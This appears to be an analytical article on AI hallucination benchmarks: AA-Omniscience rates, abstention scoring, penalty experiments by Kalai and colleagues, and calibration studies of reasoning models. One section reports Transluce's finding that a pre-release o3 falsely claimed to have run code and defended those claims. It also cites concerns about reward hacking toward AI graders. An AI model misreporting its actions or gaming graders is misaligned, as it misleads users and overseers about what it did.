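Most of the training experiments used models small enough for researchers to train many times. Outsiders can't retrain the large commercial models that most people use, so they have to test the released versions.

One of the largest such tests is AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of, for example, admitting that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It had published figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and two Gemini 4 models in October. Its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, adds a second setting for Gemini 4 Carbon and a small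 model called LFM3-1.7B. The setting, called "effort", controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | Not given | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

### What the hallucination rate measures

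Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original test. The models had no search tools or documents to consult. The instructions told them to admit it if they didn't know an answer, because this was better than getting it wrong, but not how much better. A grading model then put each reply into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The rate is

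hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This formula leaves out right answers, so it misses lucky guesses. A wrong answer may also come from a model that had good reason to be confident, rather than from a guess. A reply that admits ignorance but names two possible answers counts as not attempted, even if one of them is right.

The rate also depends on how much a model knows. Suppose two models judge their chances perfectly and answer only when they are more than 50% sure. One has a 90% chance of being right on 60 of 100 questions and a 10% chance on the rest. It gets 54 right and 6 wrong and abstains on 40, so its hallucination rate is 6/(6+40), or 13%. The other has a 90% chance on 90 questions and a 10% chance on the rest. It gets 81 right and 9 wrong and abstains on 10, so its rate is 9/(9+10), or 47%. The two models are equally honest and cautious, but the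 one that knows more has a much higher rate.

At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, the highest on the test. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must get about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it fails to answer correctly that it gets wrong, is therefore about 57% (12 out of 21). Of its answers that are either right or wrong, about 87% are right. These figures would fit a model that guesses too readily, but also one that knows a lot and abstains sensibly.

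Whether Fable 5.2 is better than a more cautious model depends on how harmful errors are. Only settings of Fable 5.2 have a net score above 64, so Gemini 4 Argon can't have answered more than about 66% correctly. Suppose it answered 60% correctly and about 1.6% wrongly. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Argon about 58, but with a three-point penalty, Fable 5.2 scores 43 and Argon about 55.

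### A leaderboard that rewards abstention

When AA-Omniscience came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) criticized grading without a penalty for errors on much the same grounds as Kalai and colleagues. It has since added the test to its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on the test 10% of the index's weight and one minus the hallucination rate 5%.

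This measure rewards abstaining over guessing wrong, but because it is a ratio, it behaves strangely for very accurate models. The table starts from approximate figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and changes the result on one question in a hundred.

| Change | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Points in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 57% | 10.04 |
| An abstention becomes a right answer | 80% | 60% | 10.00 |
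| A wrong answer becomes a right answer | 80% | 55% | 10.25 |
| A wrong answer becomes an abstention | 79% | 52% | 10.28 |

At this level, a model loses points when it gives a right answer instead of abstaining. The right answer shrinks the group of questions it didn't answer correctly, so its existing errors make up a larger share of that group. For a model with 40% accuracy and a 50% rate, the same change would add about 0.06 points. The net score doesn't have this problem, because it adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, whatever the model's other results. If a developer trained a model directly on such a ranking, the reward would have the same defect.

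### How quickly the figures change

The original test had 6,000 questions. The current version has 3,000 and leaves out many of the questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and had the best net score, 4.8, because it made fewer errors.

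Google's models have changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original test. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of 38 percentage points for that model's successor, and the Gemini 4 models have rates of 4% to 11% on the revised test. The new questions are unlikely to explain such a large change, so a developer can evidently make a leading model much more willing to abstain. But the figures don't show how Google did it. An abstention reward, supervised examples of refusals, or an instruction added to every conversation could each have this effect.

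Developers' own figures can differ greatly from those of other tests. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Within a few hours, the stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% for GPT-6 Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told Fortune it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. Rates of 2% in one test and 59% in another need not conflict, because the tests may use different questions and denominators.

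### Telling released models the scoring rule

AA-Omniscience's instructions tell models that abstaining is better than being wrong, but don't give the scores. Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of stating the scores in the question. In February 2026 they gave four models the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president.

They also tried a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers the question twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the approximate percentages of right, wrong and abstained responses when no scoring rule was stated, calculated from the published scores.

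| Model | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

For all four models, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones. For GPT-5, it removed about 7 right answers and 30 wrong ones per hundred questions. But accuracy fell for every model, so a company that judged its models by accuracy would reject the check. A penalty of about half a point per wrong answer would be enough to make the check worthwhile for all four.

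Kalai and colleagues then stated the grading rule in each question. They expressed it as a credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty for errors. The scores below are points per hundred questions, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
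| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and adding the check helped further. When the stated rule had no penalty, the check was used to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by one or two points. A company using such tests would therefore have a reason to adopt the check whatever the penalty.

The models still answered far too often when errors carried large penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question. The instructions included the threshold, so the required level of caution was clear. Either the models overestimated their chances of being right, or they didn't use their estimates correctly when deciding whether to answer.

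Kalai and colleagues used default settings and note that this was not a controlled comparison between the models. The check also requires three model calls instead of one.

### The same knowledge with different habits

OpenAI's summary of the work compared o4-mini, which almost never abstained on SimpleQA, with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half the questions. Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison, this time also telling the models to make their best guess because only right answers would earn credit.

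| Instruction | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| None | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Make your best guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Make your best guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given the instruction, GPT-5-mini guessed nearly as often as o4-mini and was slightly more accurate. The two models apparently have about the same amount of knowledge but respond differently when uncertain.

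The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly. When the instruction reduced its abstentions by 61.7 points, its share of right answers rose by 5.8 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. The newer model must therefore have some usable signal of when it doesn't know an answer. Whatever OpenAI changed between the two models did not remove the ability to guess.

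### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025

Concern about guessing in released reasoning models grew in April 2025, when OpenAI published its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a report on safety tests of the two models. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 gave more correct answers than its predecessor, o1, but also about twice as many wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
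|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The hallucination rate here is defined differently from the one in AA-Omniscience. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 answered 63% of them and o3 answered 92%. Right answers rose by 12 percentage points and wrong answers by 17, which fits the exam argument's prediction for a model that had learned to attempt more questions. OpenAI noted that o3 makes more claims overall, but wrote that understanding the cause would take more research and did not attribute it to the reward.

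In the same month, the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. An early version of o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, such as running code, and defended these claims when the user questioned them. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

Transluce suggested that outcome-only rewards could contribute, but it also proposed an explanation unrelated to the reward. OpenAI's system removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model could no longer see that reasoning and may have invented a plausible account. Transluce could test the model's behaviour but not its training, so it couldn't tell how much each cause contributed.

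GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA show that OpenAI produced a much more cautious small model within months, but complaints about OpenAI's largest models have continued. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns users about reward hacking and considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but the behaviour he describes is what one would expect if training had rewarded the model for pleasing such graders.

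### Whether reasoning models are better or worse at expressing doubt

Three research groups compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in 2025, and at first sight their results clash.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, for instance because nobody knows the answer or because the question omits a necessary fact or contains a false assumption. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. This resembles the loss of refusals that Shi and colleagues produced in a controlled experiment. However, the reasoning models in the before-and-after comparisons had learned to reason through supervised training on other models' worked solutions, which end in an answer, and not through reinforcement learning.

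In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models by how they were trained. On factual questions, models that had supervised training on worked reasoning followed by reinforcement learning with checked answers generally hallucinated less. Models that had only one of these stages hallucinated more. This fits the results of *AbstentionBench*, whose paired models had only the supervised stage, and is evidence against blaming outcome-only rewards alone. However, the models with both stages tended to come from large developers with more data and more elaborate training methods, which could explain the difference.

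*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported the most favourable result. It compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The paper attributes this to habits such as considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps. When Yoon and colleagues removed passages showing these habits from the reasoning, calibration got worse. When they showed non-reasoning models examples of such reasoning, calibration improved without further training.

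Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Yoon and colleagues asked questions that had answers and scored the confidence the models stated. *AbstentionBench* mostly asked questions with no good answer and checked whether the models declined to answer. A model that replies "1871, but I'm only 10% sure" may be perfectly calibrated and still fail a strict test of abstention. Kalai and colleagues give an extreme example of the reverse, in which a model that always answers correctly with 0% confidence never hallucinates but has the largest possible calibration error.

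The type of question also matters, since a model that is good at spotting flawed questions may still be poor at judging its own memory. But these differences don't fully explain the conflicting results, because Damani and colleagues also measured stated confidence and found that outcome-only training made it less useful for identifying wrong answers. The results probably still differ because Yoon and colleagues compared whole models, including the long reasoning the models write before stating a confidence. Writing out alternatives may improve calibration more than the reward harms it. Yoon and colleagues' success with untrained models supports this, since it shows that the reasoning can help even if the reward doesn't change.

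### Why these comparisons can't isolate the reward

To measure the effect of a grading rule, a researcher has to train the same model on the same data with two different rules. Released models differ in many other ways, and several of those differences affect abstention at least as much as a reward might:

- **Effort.** Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. This is one released model with one training history, so the reward can't explain the gap.
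- **Instructions.** GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions in one condition and 1.5% in the other. A company can add instructions of this kind to every conversation without users seeing them.
- **Size.** Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models are more accurate but do not consistently have lower hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B, one of the smallest models tested, has one of the lowest rates. A small model can abstain correctly on most hard questions because it knows almost none of the answers.
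- **Data.** In the 2025 test, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. A single habit of guessing or abstaining would not produce this pattern, so differences in what the models had learned probably contributed.
- **Tools.** AA-Omniscience measures what a model remembers. Many people use the same models with web search, where a model that is unsure can look up the answer instead of choosing between guessing and abstaining.

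Two models from the same company and generation can differ widely in how often they admit uncertainty. In experiments by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on about 86% of the SimpleQA questions it failed to get right, while GPT-5-mini did so on about 25%. The researchers tested both models on the same questions with the same procedure. The difference might come from the models' size, the reward, or another part of the training.

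Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right, because companies mostly don't publish their training methods. OpenAI hasn't disclosed even the number of parameters in GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. A company could settle much of the question by publishing the reward used at each stage of training and testing abstention on saved copies of the model from before and after each stage, with the same instructions and effort setting. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the training questions, it would also need to train a second copy with a different reward.
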